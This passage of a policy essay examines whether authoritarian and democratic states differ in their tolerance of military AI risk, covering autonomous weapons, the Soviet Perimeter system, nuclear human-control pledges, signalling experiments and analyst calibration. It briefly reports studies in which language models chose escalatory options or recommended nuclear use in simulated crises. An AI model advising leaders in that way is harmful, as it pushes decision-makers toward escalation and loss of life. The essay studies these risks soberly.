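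Work also defended some American and allied automation. He cited Israel's Iron Dome air defence system, which ignores incoming rockets that it calculates will land harmlessly, and he thought no human could react fast enough to fight off a serious cyberattack. He explained these examples by the situation and the Soviet one by the character of the regime, the pattern that correspondence bias predicts. He may still have been right about the Soviet Union, but he did not consider whether Soviet planners also needed speed.

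The hypothesis fit his wider argument that people were America's main military advantage. A month earlier, he had said that an authoritarian rival would have to change its military, and eventually its society, to compete with American methods, according to the transcript in the Department of War's *Reagan Defense Forum*.

Work repeated the claim in 2016, again citing the Soviet plan, as Brookings' *Technology and the Third Offset foster innovation* records. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had set up, made a different claim when it predicted that Russia and China would field AI systems after less rigorous testing than American ones. Testing is a separate matter from autonomy, since a state can thoroughly test a fully autonomous weapon or field a poorly tested one that a human controls.

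### Would a dictator trust a machine?

There are three arguments for Work's claim. Authoritarian rulers distrust their subordinates, so they would like to replace them with machines that cannot desert or stage a coup. They face weaker legal limits, because no independent court or legislature can stop them. They also fear losing to stronger opponents, so they will accept an unreliable machine if it is faster. The third argument has little to do with regime type, since democracies fear losing wars too.

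Distrust can also be a reason not to delegate to machines, since a ruler who prizes control may not want to give it to software. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) points out that authoritarian states rely on coercion but cannot threaten an AI agent into obedience. RAND's *How Chinese Military Decisions About Adopting Mission Command Could Affect a Future...* (2026) describes a related tension in China, where some military researchers want to let junior commanders decide more for themselves but Beijing prefers central political control. According to Bresnick's *China Bets Big on Military AI*, this preference may limit the use even of AI that only gives advice.

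A suspicious ruler could prefer either a general or a machine, because distrust of people makes the machine more attractive and fear of losing control makes it less so. If he thinks a general will botch or disobey an order 5% of the time and a machine will malfunction 3% of the time, he should prefer the machine. If he also sees a 4% chance that an enemy has tampered with it, its total failure rate is about 7%, and he should prefer the general. Choosing the machine wouldn't show that he tolerates more risk, because he may simply think it is safer.

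A ruler could also automate the work of his officers while keeping the most important decisions for himself. That would address both kinds of distrust, but it would not be the total automation Work predicted.

### What Chinese officers write

*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 100 articles from January 2024 to July 2025 and found great enthusiasm for using AI to speed up the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. Two authors from an air defence brigade described a system that would assign targets to weapons and complete the chain autonomously. Researchers at China's National University of Defense Technology expected groups of unmanned systems to become the "main actors" in war.

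Worries about reliability are common in the same literature. Chinese authors wrote that their forces lack realistic combat data, that enemies could feed AI false signals, and that AI could make errors so unlike human ones that officers would miss them. An instructor at an army college argued that because AI cannot take responsibility for its actions, its users need clear rules about who is accountable. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How China's PLA Could Use Tech Like ChatGPT* also reports that Chinese military writers repeatedly stress keeping a human involved.

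*China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024), an earlier survey from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reached a similar conclusion. Many of the Chinese experts had misgivings about using untrustworthy AI in war, and CSET noted that this was contrary to some American accounts. They feared that it would kill civilians, hit friendly forces or escalate a conflict. They also appeared worried that China's own military standards and testing were too weak. That worry gives some support to the American prediction about poor testing, but the experts' misgivings contradict the idea that nobody in China is concerned about the risks.

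The two surveys differ on escalation. According to CSET's *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict*, many Chinese defence experts feared that AI could cause uncontrollable escalation, even nuclear escalation. Wang and colleagues found little discussion of escalation or loss of control. They covered later articles, many of them engineering papers on subjects such as radar and drone formations, which would seldom discuss escalation anyway. Officers may also have become less worried about it, or less free to say so.

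Wang and colleagues found no articles specifically about making military AI "politically reliable", though Chinese civilian regulators have written many rules on what AI may generate. This gap counts against the view that rulers who prize control will distrust machines. Wang and colleagues suggest that the Chinese military may assume its systems will be politically reliable.

Chinese authors also accuse the United States of the recklessness that Americans expect of China. Researchers at the defence university warned that autonomous weapons would make a "hegemonic country" more willing to intervene abroad. When Google loosened its limits on military uses of AI, an official Chinese military account said this could open "Pandora's box".

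### Weapons in use and on trial

Published articles may not reflect what armed forces do. Wang and colleagues found many reports of Chinese units using AI in logistics, but only conceptual discussion of using it to speed up combat decisions. In January 2026, Chinese state television reported on tests in which one operator controlled more than 200 drones that divided tasks among themselves. The operator was still in charge of the group, but the report does not establish who would approve each strike. Kania (2020) warned that Chinese weapons advertised as "autonomous" are difficult to evaluate and may differ widely in how much they do alone.

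Russia's record is mixed. Its Uran-9 robotic combat vehicle performed badly in Syria in 2018, when operators repeatedly lost contact with it. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence said a newer Russian drone, the V2U, could find and choose targets by itself. Ukraine had an interest in making the weapon sound alarming, but the claim is plausible because jamming often cuts the link between a drone and its pilot.

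Ukraine has the same problem and has also developed drones that can finish an attack after losing contact. In 2023 one Ukrainian manufacturer said its drones had already carried out a few strikes without human oversight. Most drones on both sides still had human pilots when Wang and colleagues wrote.

### What Perimeter left to people

The Soviet Union came closest to Work's prediction with Perimeter, a system for retaliating if a nuclear attack killed the country's leaders. War on the Rocks calls it an automated launch system, and it is known in the West as the Dead Hand. In his 2009 book of that name, the journalist David Hoffman describes a more limited system, which went on duty in 1985 and worked roughly as follows:

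1. In a crisis, senior leaders could activate Perimeter and give advance permission to retaliate.
2. Sensors looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and the system checked whether it could still communicate with the military leadership.
3. If it detected explosions and could not reach the leadership, authority passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker.
4. The officers could then launch special rockets that would radio firing orders to the surviving nuclear missiles.

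The machinery therefore detected the attack and transmitted the orders, while people switched the system on and made the final decision. According to Hoffman, the Soviet Union considered a version without the duty officers but rejected it. It is uncertain how freely those officers would have chosen, alone in a bunker with every signal indicating that their country had been destroyed.

Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who had worked on Perimeter, thought it made war less likely because leaders who knew that retaliation was certain could wait out a doubtful warning instead of firing at once. In theory, an automatic system can also deter an enemy, but only if the enemy knows about it. Moscow kept Perimeter secret, so it seems more likely that the system was meant to reassure Soviet leaders. Some media reports say that Perimeter now uses AI, but nobody has confirmed this publicly.

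The United States also feared losing its leaders in a first strike. From 1961 to 1990 it kept a command aircraft in the air at all times, with a general aboard who could order retaliation, and from 1967 it had its own rockets for transmitting launch orders. The comparison gives Work some support, because Washington relied on generals where Moscow relied partly on sensors. But even in an emergency this extreme, the Soviet Union left the last step to a few fairly junior officers.

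### American rules and nuclear pledges

American limits on autonomous weapons are looser than many people assume. The Pentagon's 2023 directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every target. Senior officials must review some weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary can waive these reviews in cases of urgent military need. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from an American advocacy group, notes that the defence secretary wants the military to adopt AI at "wartime speed", and asks Congress to guarantee by law a minimum of human involvement in lethal decisions. The group can lobby publicly for such a law, which would be much harder in China.

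Several governments have made firmer promises about nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France said they would keep humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use them. On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Peru, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In May of that year an American official had asked China and Russia for such a statement, and Russia had not made one by the time of the meeting.

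The statement by Biden and Xi is narrower than the 2022 promise because it covers the decision but does not mention the information behind it. If an AI warning system wrongly recommended a launch in 1% of years and leaders followed the recommendation 90% of the time, the chance of a mistaken launch would be 0.9% a year. If they followed it only 1% of the time, the chance would be 0.01%. Both cases would satisfy the statement because a human makes the decision.

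In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Other officers might have trusted the machine. *What is Human in Judgment* (2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy with 702 members of the public in nine countries, and found some evidence that the cadets had a better sense of AI's benefits and risks. It surveyed no Chinese or Russian officers, so it cannot show whether officers in those countries would be more likely to defer to a machine.

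AI advisers could also push leaders towards war. According to CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address*, the Chinese model Qwen2 chose the escalatory option almost 45% of the time in simulated foreign policy crises, but two American models, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, were about as bad. In another study, DeepSeek recommended using nuclear weapons more than 10% of the time. These results are weak evidence of either government's intentions, and the three models in the first study date from 2024.

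These pledges are hard to verify because software, unlike missiles that an inspector can count, is easy to hide or change, and no state will show a rival how its launch orders work. The statement by Biden and Xi includes no inspections and leaves out conventional weapons, where the China analyst Larry Wortzel sees an aggressive Chinese push towards autonomy. He told The Washington Times (2025) that in a crisis, adversaries might misread which Chinese decisions humans were making. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep humans in charge, and suggest that automation might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground.

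### How fear of a race can reduce testing

In 2016, Work asked how the United States should respond if its competitors built "Terminators" that made decisions faster than humans, even if those decisions were bad. His hypothesis makes this problem worse, because a government that expects its rival to automate has a reason to automate first.

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, similarly argues that governments may field systems before testing them properly if they believe they are in a race. He says military AI was not an arms race in the usual sense, since it took up only about 0.7% of the US defence budget in 2020.

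Suppose six more months of testing would cut the chance of a serious failure in a new system from 20% to 10%, and the state would lose 100 if the system failed. The extra testing reduces its expected loss by 10. The state would also lose 80 if a rival attacked during those six months. If the chance of such an attack is 5%, waiting adds an expected loss of 4, so the state should keep testing. If the state wrongly puts the chance at 15%, it will calculate an expected loss of 12 and field the system early, even though its tolerance for risk is the same.

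Scharre's main example of rushed testing is an American aircraft, the V-22 Osprey. Its developers carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme's manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than finishing the tests. The case shows that a democracy can cut testing under pressure, but it supports Scharre's argument only indirectly because the pressure came from a budget rather than a rival.

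Scharre accepts that Russia and China are less concerned about safety than the United States, and notes that Soviet and Russian submarines have had a much higher accident rate than American ones. But he cites a 2019 RAND assessment that American testing of military AI was "nowhere close" to ensuring safety. Even if Chinese testing is worse, American officials' repeated warnings of a race could make testing worse in both countries.

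### Regime type or military need?

The best way to separate the two explanations is to compare different regimes that faced the same military problem.

| Military problem | Authoritarian state | Democracy |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming cuts the link to a drone | Russia reportedly fields drones that choose their own targets | Ukraine develops drones that can finish an attack alone |
| Enemy radars are hard to find | China bought Israel's Harpy | Israel built the Harpy, which finds and attacks radars by itself |
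| A nuclear strike may kill the leaders | The Soviet Union used sensors and duty officers | The United States kept a general in the air |

Only the nuclear comparison shows a clear difference in the direction Work expected. The comparisons cover a few well-known cases and don't show how often each state uses its weapons in autonomous mode. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compared government AI systems outside the military under different regimes and similarly found that features such as overreliance on automation did not correspond neatly to regime type.

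China and Russia are both authoritarian and both have weaker armed forces than the United States, so it is hard to tell from them alone whether regime type or military weakness makes a state readier to hand decisions to machines. Ukraine, a democracy fighting a stronger enemy, has embraced autonomous drones at least as openly as Russia has. This suggests that being outnumbered and facing signal jamming matter more than regime type, at least for small weapons in a war for survival.

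Regime type could still matter indirectly. The Chinese military uses the phrase "five incapables" for tasks its officers often struggle with, including judging a situation and making decisions independently. Wang and colleagues think the military may use advanced AI to make up for these weaknesses. If officers struggle partly because the system discourages initiative, the regime has helped create the military need for automation. Better training could reduce that need without a change of regime.

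## What evidence would correct a wrong view of a rival's risk tolerance?

Much of what governments cite about a rival's caution would look nearly the same whether the rival was cautious or not. Suppose an analyst puts the chance that a rival government is reckless about AI at 60%, and the rival then publishes a safety rule. The analyst thinks that a cautious government would publish such a rule 70% of the time and a reckless one 50% of the time, since rules are cheap and make a good impression. The chance that the rival is reckless is now

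(0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.7) ≈ 52%.

Suppose instead that the rival holds back its leading model for several months, and loses money and ground by doing so. The analyst would expect this from 40% of cautious governments but only 10% of reckless ones, so the estimate falls to

(0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.4) ≈ 27%.

A cautious government is more likely to publish the rule than to accept the delay, but the delay is much better evidence of caution. A cautious government is four times as likely as a reckless one to accept the delay, but only 1.4 times as likely to publish the rule. If the rival has a leading model and doesn't delay it, the estimated probability that the rival is reckless should rise to about 69%.

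A developer that releases a dangerous model may accept the danger or may not believe in it, and an analyst can treat these as separate explanations. In the table, a rival that accepts the danger has an 80% chance of releasing early, compared with 70% for one that doesn't believe in it and 20% for a cautious, informed one. After clear proof of the danger, the rival that accepts it has a 10% chance of delaying its next model, and the other two each have a 50% chance.

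| Explanation | At the start | After an early release | After the rival sees proof of the danger and delays its next model |
|---|---|---|---|
| It accepts the danger | 30% | 45% | 14% |
| It didn't believe in the danger | 30% | 40% | 62% |
| It is cautious and informed | 40% | 15% | 24% |

The later delay separates the first two explanations because by then the rival knows the odds, whereas the early release barely separates them. An observer can sometimes set up this test by sharing its own evidence of a danger and watching how the rival responds, though the evidence might also teach the rival how to build something harmful.

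### Indicators for AI

The next table repeats the calculation for several things a government could watch for. The probabilities are illustrative guesses, and each row starts again from 60%.

| Indicator | Chance if reckless | Chance if cautious | 60% becomes | How a rival could fake it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes a safety rule | 50% | 70% | 52% | Never apply it |
| Spends more on safety | 40% | 60% | 50% | Relabel ordinary engineering as safety work |
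| Reports accidents promptly | 20% | 50% | 38% | Report small accidents and hide large ones |
| Gives inspectors access | 10% | 30% | 33% | Show them one site and use another |
| Enforces a safety rule against a leading company | 10% | 35% | 30% | Punish the company for political reasons and cite safety |
| Delays a leading model | 10% | 40% | 27% | Blame safety for a delay caused by technical trouble |

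Most of China's public record on AI so far belongs in the upper rows.

Faking makes an indicator less informative because a reckless rival becomes more likely to show it. If technical trouble is common and any developer can describe the resulting delay as a safety measure, the chance of seeing such a delay from a reckless rival might be 30% instead of 10%. The delay would then lower the estimate that the rival is reckless only to 53%. For the delay to be more informative, the observer needs evidence that the model was ready, such as customers who were already testing it. Inspections are harder to fake if the inspectors choose where to look and can compare the computing power they have seen with the country's total.

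An analyst who saw all six indicators and treated them as independent would cut the estimate from 60% to below 1%. The new estimate would be far too confident, because a government that wanted to look responsible before a summit could arrange several of the indicators together.

If Washington treats each Chinese accident report as proof of carelessness, Chinese developers will have a reason to stop reporting, and Washington will lose one of its better indicators of China's risk tolerance.

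### Does reassurance work when trust is low?

Even restraint that requires sacrifice may fail to persuade a suspicious observer. The political scientist Andrew Kydd argued in 2005 that two well-meaning states should always be able to overcome this problem. In his model, the states meet twice, and the stakes can differ between meetings. A well-meaning state likes mutual cooperation best, while a hostile one would rather exploit a trusting partner. If too little is at stake in the first meeting, a hostile state will also cooperate, so that it can betray its partner when more is at stake. If too much is at stake, a well-meaning state won't dare to cooperate. Kydd showed that however little the two sides trust each other at first, there is a range between these extremes in which only well-meaning states cooperate.

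In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (2020), Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, who played for money. In the second round, a benign player earned $1 if both cooperated, $0.67 for exploiting the other, $0.33 if neither cooperated and nothing for being exploited. This is the assurance game from the AI race models, with smaller payoffs. Hostile players earned $1 for exploiting the other and $0.67 for mutual cooperation. Players knew their own type and the probability that the other was benign, which was one-third, one-half or two-thirds. The first-round stakes ranged from a fifth of the second-round stakes to twice as much.

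Players responded to the cost of a gesture much as Kydd expected. Fewer than 60% of cooperative gestures came from benign players when the first-round stakes were lowest, compared with almost 85% when they were highest. Costlier gestures also increased observers' trust more. Benign pairs cooperated most often in the second round when the first-round stakes had been intermediate.

But benign pairs cooperated much less than the model predicts. When the chance of meeting a benign player was one-third, they failed to cooperate in the second round 60–80% of the time, even after middling stakes. When it was two-thirds, they still did no better than 54%.

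Some of this failure was sensible, because in the low-trust games the other player was hostile two-thirds of the time. But some players were too pessimistic. In games where a benign player should have opened with cooperation, 43% of opening moves were uncooperative. In one such condition, cooperating first was worth $0.91 on average, compared with $0.65 for refusing. Those who refused also guessed the other player's type correctly only 65% of the time, compared with 79% for those who cooperated.

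The game tests beliefs about intentions, so it bears on risk tolerance only indirectly. Yoder and Haynes accept that risk aversion may explain some of the refusals. If so, some players who refused only because they feared being exploited looked hostile to the other side, and an observer of a real arms race could likewise mistake a timid government for a hostile one.

Students playing for small sums may behave differently from ministers, but some evidence suggests that politicians also respond to costly signals. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) found in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* that such signals changed how members of Israel's Knesset judged a state's resolve. The size of the change depended on a member's general outlook on foreign policy, not on military or political experience.

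Committees may be harder to persuade than individuals. In a large experiment, Wayne, Mukaigawara, Kertzer and colleagues (*Diplomacy by Committee*, 2025) found that groups began with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did and revised them less when new information arrived. A government could reduce this problem by having each adviser write down an estimate, and what would change it, before the committee meets.

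Reminders seem to change perceptions of a rival even less than gestures do. Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, ran parallel survey experiments in the United States and China in 2020 and 2023. They prompted people to think about economic ties, nuclear weapons, the difference between offensive and defensive arms, or how each side's fear feeds the other's. None of these prompts easily reduced the sense of threat. But respondents had received no new evidence about the rival, so it was not necessarily irrational for them to keep their views.

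For AI, Kydd's logic suggests starting with steps that require a moderate sacrifice. Sharing one test result probably gives up too little to convince anyone, and no government would shut down its largest data centre as a signal. Delaying one important release while outside experts watch might fall in between.

### Imagining the rival's view, or asking for it

In a 2016 survey of the American and Chinese publics, perspective taking, or trying to imagine a situation as another actor sees it, made Americans more conciliatory but Chinese respondents readier to escalate. Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024), who ran the survey, conclude in *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* that scholars have overstated how far empathy calms a rivalry. The effect depended on what people already believed. Chinese respondents tended to see American moves as displays of resolve, and trying to see the American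 point of view strengthened that tendency.

People also struggle to imagine another person's fears accurately, even without a rivalry. *Effort versus accuracy* (Landau-Wells, 2024) studied 839 people in the United States. Some rated how much nine possible harms, such as injury or financial loss, contributed to their own concern about climate change or illegal immigration. Others guessed the ratings that people who were worried about the issue would give. A guess counted as accurate if it fell within the plausible range of worried people's answers, and the study compared the guesses with 500 sets of random answers.

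People who thought the issue dangerous guessed better than chance, while those who did not were right no more often than random answers. Their wrong guesses were off by less than random ones, so they seem to have been trying, but with a wrong picture of the worried people. Shared politics did not explain the difference, and thinking first about the worried people's emotions did not significantly help.

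The respondents were judging fellow Americans on domestic issues, and nobody had a reason to deceive them, so judging a foreign government is probably harder. An American official who finds the idea of American dominance in AI reassuring may misjudge why it frightens Beijing. Someone who thinks an AI system could never escape control may likewise misread a Chinese official who worries that one will. An agency could therefore make sure that at least one team member shares the fear in question or knows people who do.

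Perspective taking still has some uses. Abbe describes a simulated arms race in which Canadian participants who were better at it won more for their own side. When both members of a pair were good at it, they also gained more together and had more peaceful outcomes. But other experiments found that in competition, perspective taking made people more selfish, less trusting, and more willing to lie.

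Abbe recommends perspective seeking, which means gathering evidence of how the other side sees things. This includes looking for information about a rival's motives and pausing to consider evidence that contradicts the current view. A government can also volunteer its own view to the rival. In 2020 General Mark Milley, then the top US military officer, telephoned his Chinese counterpart because he believed Beijing feared an imminent American attack. Abbe thinks the call may have helped avert a crisis.

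To learn about a rival's risk tolerance, officials would need to ask more specific questions than whether it cares about safety. They could ask how likely a Chinese laboratory thought an accident was before it released a model, which test results would have stopped the release, and what the laboratory expected to lose by waiting. The answers might be false, but inspectors or later events could show that, which makes lying riskier.

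### Red teams and rewritten histories

Until 2020 the US Army taught a course at Fort Leavenworth in red teaming, in which an organisation asks a group to think like its adversary or attack its assumptions. Abbe describes an exercise from the course in which students write down how they see themselves, how they see the rival, how the rival sees them and how the rival sees itself. Mirror-image thinking shows up when each side appears virtuous to itself and untrustworthy to the other. For a study of risk, each description could include an estimate of how large a chance of disaster the country being described would accept.

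Team B was a kind of red team whose organisers picked members who already took a pessimistic view of Soviet intentions. A team told to argue in one direction will tend to move an estimate that way, whether or not that makes it more accurate. It would be safer to set up two teams with randomly assigned members, one arguing that the agency has overrated the rival's risk tolerance and the other that it has underrated it.

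Analysts can also ask how they would see the rival today if history had gone differently. Scoblic, Karvetski and Tetlock (2021), in *Did Sino-American Relations Have to Deteriorate?*, tried a structured version of this:

1. They interviewed 15 experts and sorted opinion on China into four schools, according to how aggressive and how capable each school thought China was.
2. They estimated what probability each school would give to five possible futures, such as a Chinese military attack within ten years.
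3. They chose four changes to the past, such as a United States that never invaded Iraq or Afghanistan.
4. They estimated how each change would alter a school's view of China now, and recalculated all the forecasts.

Imagining a different past changed the forecasts surprisingly little, and never turned a likely future into an unlikely one. The school most worried about China estimated that greater Taiwanese spending on defence would have lowered the chance of an attack from 39% to 32%.

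In this pilot, the researchers supplied all the probabilities from what experts had said or written. The small movements may therefore reflect the researchers' reading of the experts more than the experts' own beliefs. The method would be more useful if analysts gave their own figures. An analyst might say that a six-month safety delay would be strong evidence of Chinese caution. Colleagues could then ask what the analyst would think today if Beijing had imposed one in 2025. If the analyst's view would be the same, the analyst does not treat a delay as evidence, and no future delay is likely to change that view.

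### Keeping score

Officials cannot know how far to trust their estimates unless someone checks them. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the statements turn out to be true. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, measured it in 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO members and partner countries. They made over 63,000 judgements, mostly about current facts, such as whether NATO spends more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

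The officials were badly overconfident. Statements they gave a 90% chance were true only 57–58% of the time, and statements they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. When they claimed to be certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.250 they would have got by answering 50% to everything. The statements they rated as likelier were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit. Moving every answer towards 50% would have improved the scores of 96% of the officials.

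Overconfidence also makes a wrong view harder to correct with later evidence. The costly delay that lowers an analyst's confidence from 60% to 27% would lower it only to 69% for one who started at 90%.

The officials also tended to accept whatever statement Friedman put to them. For 280 questions, he asked half the participants about a claim and the other half about its opposite. The two average probabilities should add up to 100%, but they added up to 110%. An agency that asks only "Is the rival reckless?" may therefore overestimate the probability that it is. Suppose one group of analysts puts the chance that the rival is reckless at 60%, and another group puts the chance that it is cautious at 50%. Scaling both down to total 100% gives about 55% for reckless.

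Friedman gave some participants about two minutes of reading on how overconfident earlier officials had been, which helped a little. Their average score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others (lower is better). The improvement is impressive for two minutes, but the trained officials still did worse than someone who always answered 50%. Each person took only one survey, so nobody knows how long the effect lasted.

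These were quick answers to survey questions, whereas real assessments take longer and go through review. In an earlier study that Friedman describes, David Mandel and Alan Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts and found them underconfident. Friedman suggests treating a confident "likely" as closer to 60% than 90%, which seems reasonable for an official's first impression. The same correction could discard useful information if applied to a carefully reviewed estimate. Each agency would have to score its own estimates to learn which correction it needs.

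Estimates of a rival's risk tolerance are especially hard to score because the true level is never directly revealed. Analysts can instead forecast events that depend on it, such as whether a named company will postpone a release after a failed safety test. They would also have to record how dangerous they think the company believes the release to be and what it would lose by waiting, so that if the forecast is wrong, they can tell which part of the assessment failed.

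### Testing the analyst's software

Analysts who use language models to summarise reports or suggest estimates may bring the models' biases about particular countries into their assessments. The simulated crises tested how readily Chinese and American models escalate, and the models often did. A model used for threat assessment also needs to be tested for whether it judges the same conduct differently when the country's name is changed.

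An agency could write a set of realistic case files about an AI accident, then run each file through the tool several times, with the developer described as American, Chinese, French or from an unnamed country. Suppose the tool puts the chance of recklessness at 55% for the American version, 60% for the unnamed one and 70% for the Chinese one. The gap may be justified, since a country's name gives some information about its laws and past conduct. But if an analyst starts at 60% because of China's record, and lets the tool raise the figure to 70% for the same reason, the analyst has counted that record twice.

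Testers should also run the files in both Chinese and English, and ask about caution as well as recklessness, as Friedman did with his paired questions. If the tool gives 70% for "reckless" and 50% for "cautious" on the same file, its answer depends on the wording. Finally, they should score its forecasts for each country against what happened, because a tool could treat every country alike in the name-swapping test and still be wrong about all of them.

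If ten analysts reach the same view after consulting the same software, their agreement may be little better evidence than one analyst's opinion. An agency could guard against this by collecting each analyst's estimate before anyone sees the software's.

### The missing study

Nobody has published a study that measures how much AI risk American and Chinese decision-makers would accept and how well each group predicts the other's answers. Plous surveyed politicians about arms preferences, and Hsee and Weber asked students about gambles. The closest recent model for such a study is *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby, Monten and colleagues, 2026). It compared surveys of 4,852 American foreign policy elites and 13,687 members of the public, and found that the elites thought the public was more isolationist than it was. The elites relied mainly on stereotypes of the public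 and did not simply project their own views onto it. If they misjudge their compatriots, their view of Chinese officials deserves at least as much scrutiny.

The missing study would recruit officials and AI developers in both countries and match them by role and seniority. To isolate risk tolerance, it would have to specify the odds and the stakes. Each participant could read about a finished AI system. Deploying it gains 10 if it works and loses 100 if it causes an accident, while waiting brings no gain or loss. The researchers would vary the chance of an accident and record the level at which half of each group would rather wait. A risk-neutral group would switch at 9.1%, as in the first section's example. Suppose the Americans switch at 4% and the Chinese at 5%, but the Americans predict that the Chinese will switch at 15%. The Americans would have mistaken a cautious group for a risk-seeking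 one. To make the losses comparable, the researchers would probably have to state them in money, which leaves out some of what people fear about AI.

Participants would also answer the third section's real-world questions about accidents, waiting and mutual restraint. They would predict the other groups' answers too, with a prize for accuracy.

The largest obstacle is that participants may not answer honestly, particularly Chinese officials, who may give the party's view. A partial solution is to have each participant toss a coin in private, answer yes if it lands heads and answer truthfully if it lands tails. No single yes then reveals what that participant believes. If 62% of a group say yes, about 50 points come from heads and the other 12 come from the half who answered truthfully, so about 24% of the group would truthfully answer yes. The coin toss makes this estimate less precise, and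 with 200 participants the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points either way. The method also works only if participants trust the instructions.

Recruiting participants may be easier than it sounds, at least in the West. Friedman got more than 90% of most groups to take part by placing his survey in military courses and giving each official personal feedback. Chinese officials do not attend those courses, so a Chinese university would have to run that half of the study, perhaps with a partner in a third country. It might be best to start with developers, because many of them already publish and attend conferences together.

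The researchers would then compare the answers with what the companies do. Participants would forecast events in both countries over the next two years, such as safety delays, accident reports and penalties for breaking rules, and a panel from other countries would decide what had happened. The answers deserve some weight if companies whose staff say they would stop at a low risk of an accident do stop more often. If those companies go ahead anyway, their staff's earlier forecasts would help explain why. They may have acted out of fear if they had expected the rival to rush, but going ahead is harder to excuse if they had expected it to wait. The first results would be tentative because two years would yield only a few events.

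Both governments might also have a reason to refuse. A country that learns its rival will stop at a 4% risk could try to get ahead by accepting 6%, so a cautious government may prefer to keep its caution private. Publishing only group averages, for both countries on the same day, would reduce this danger but not remove it.
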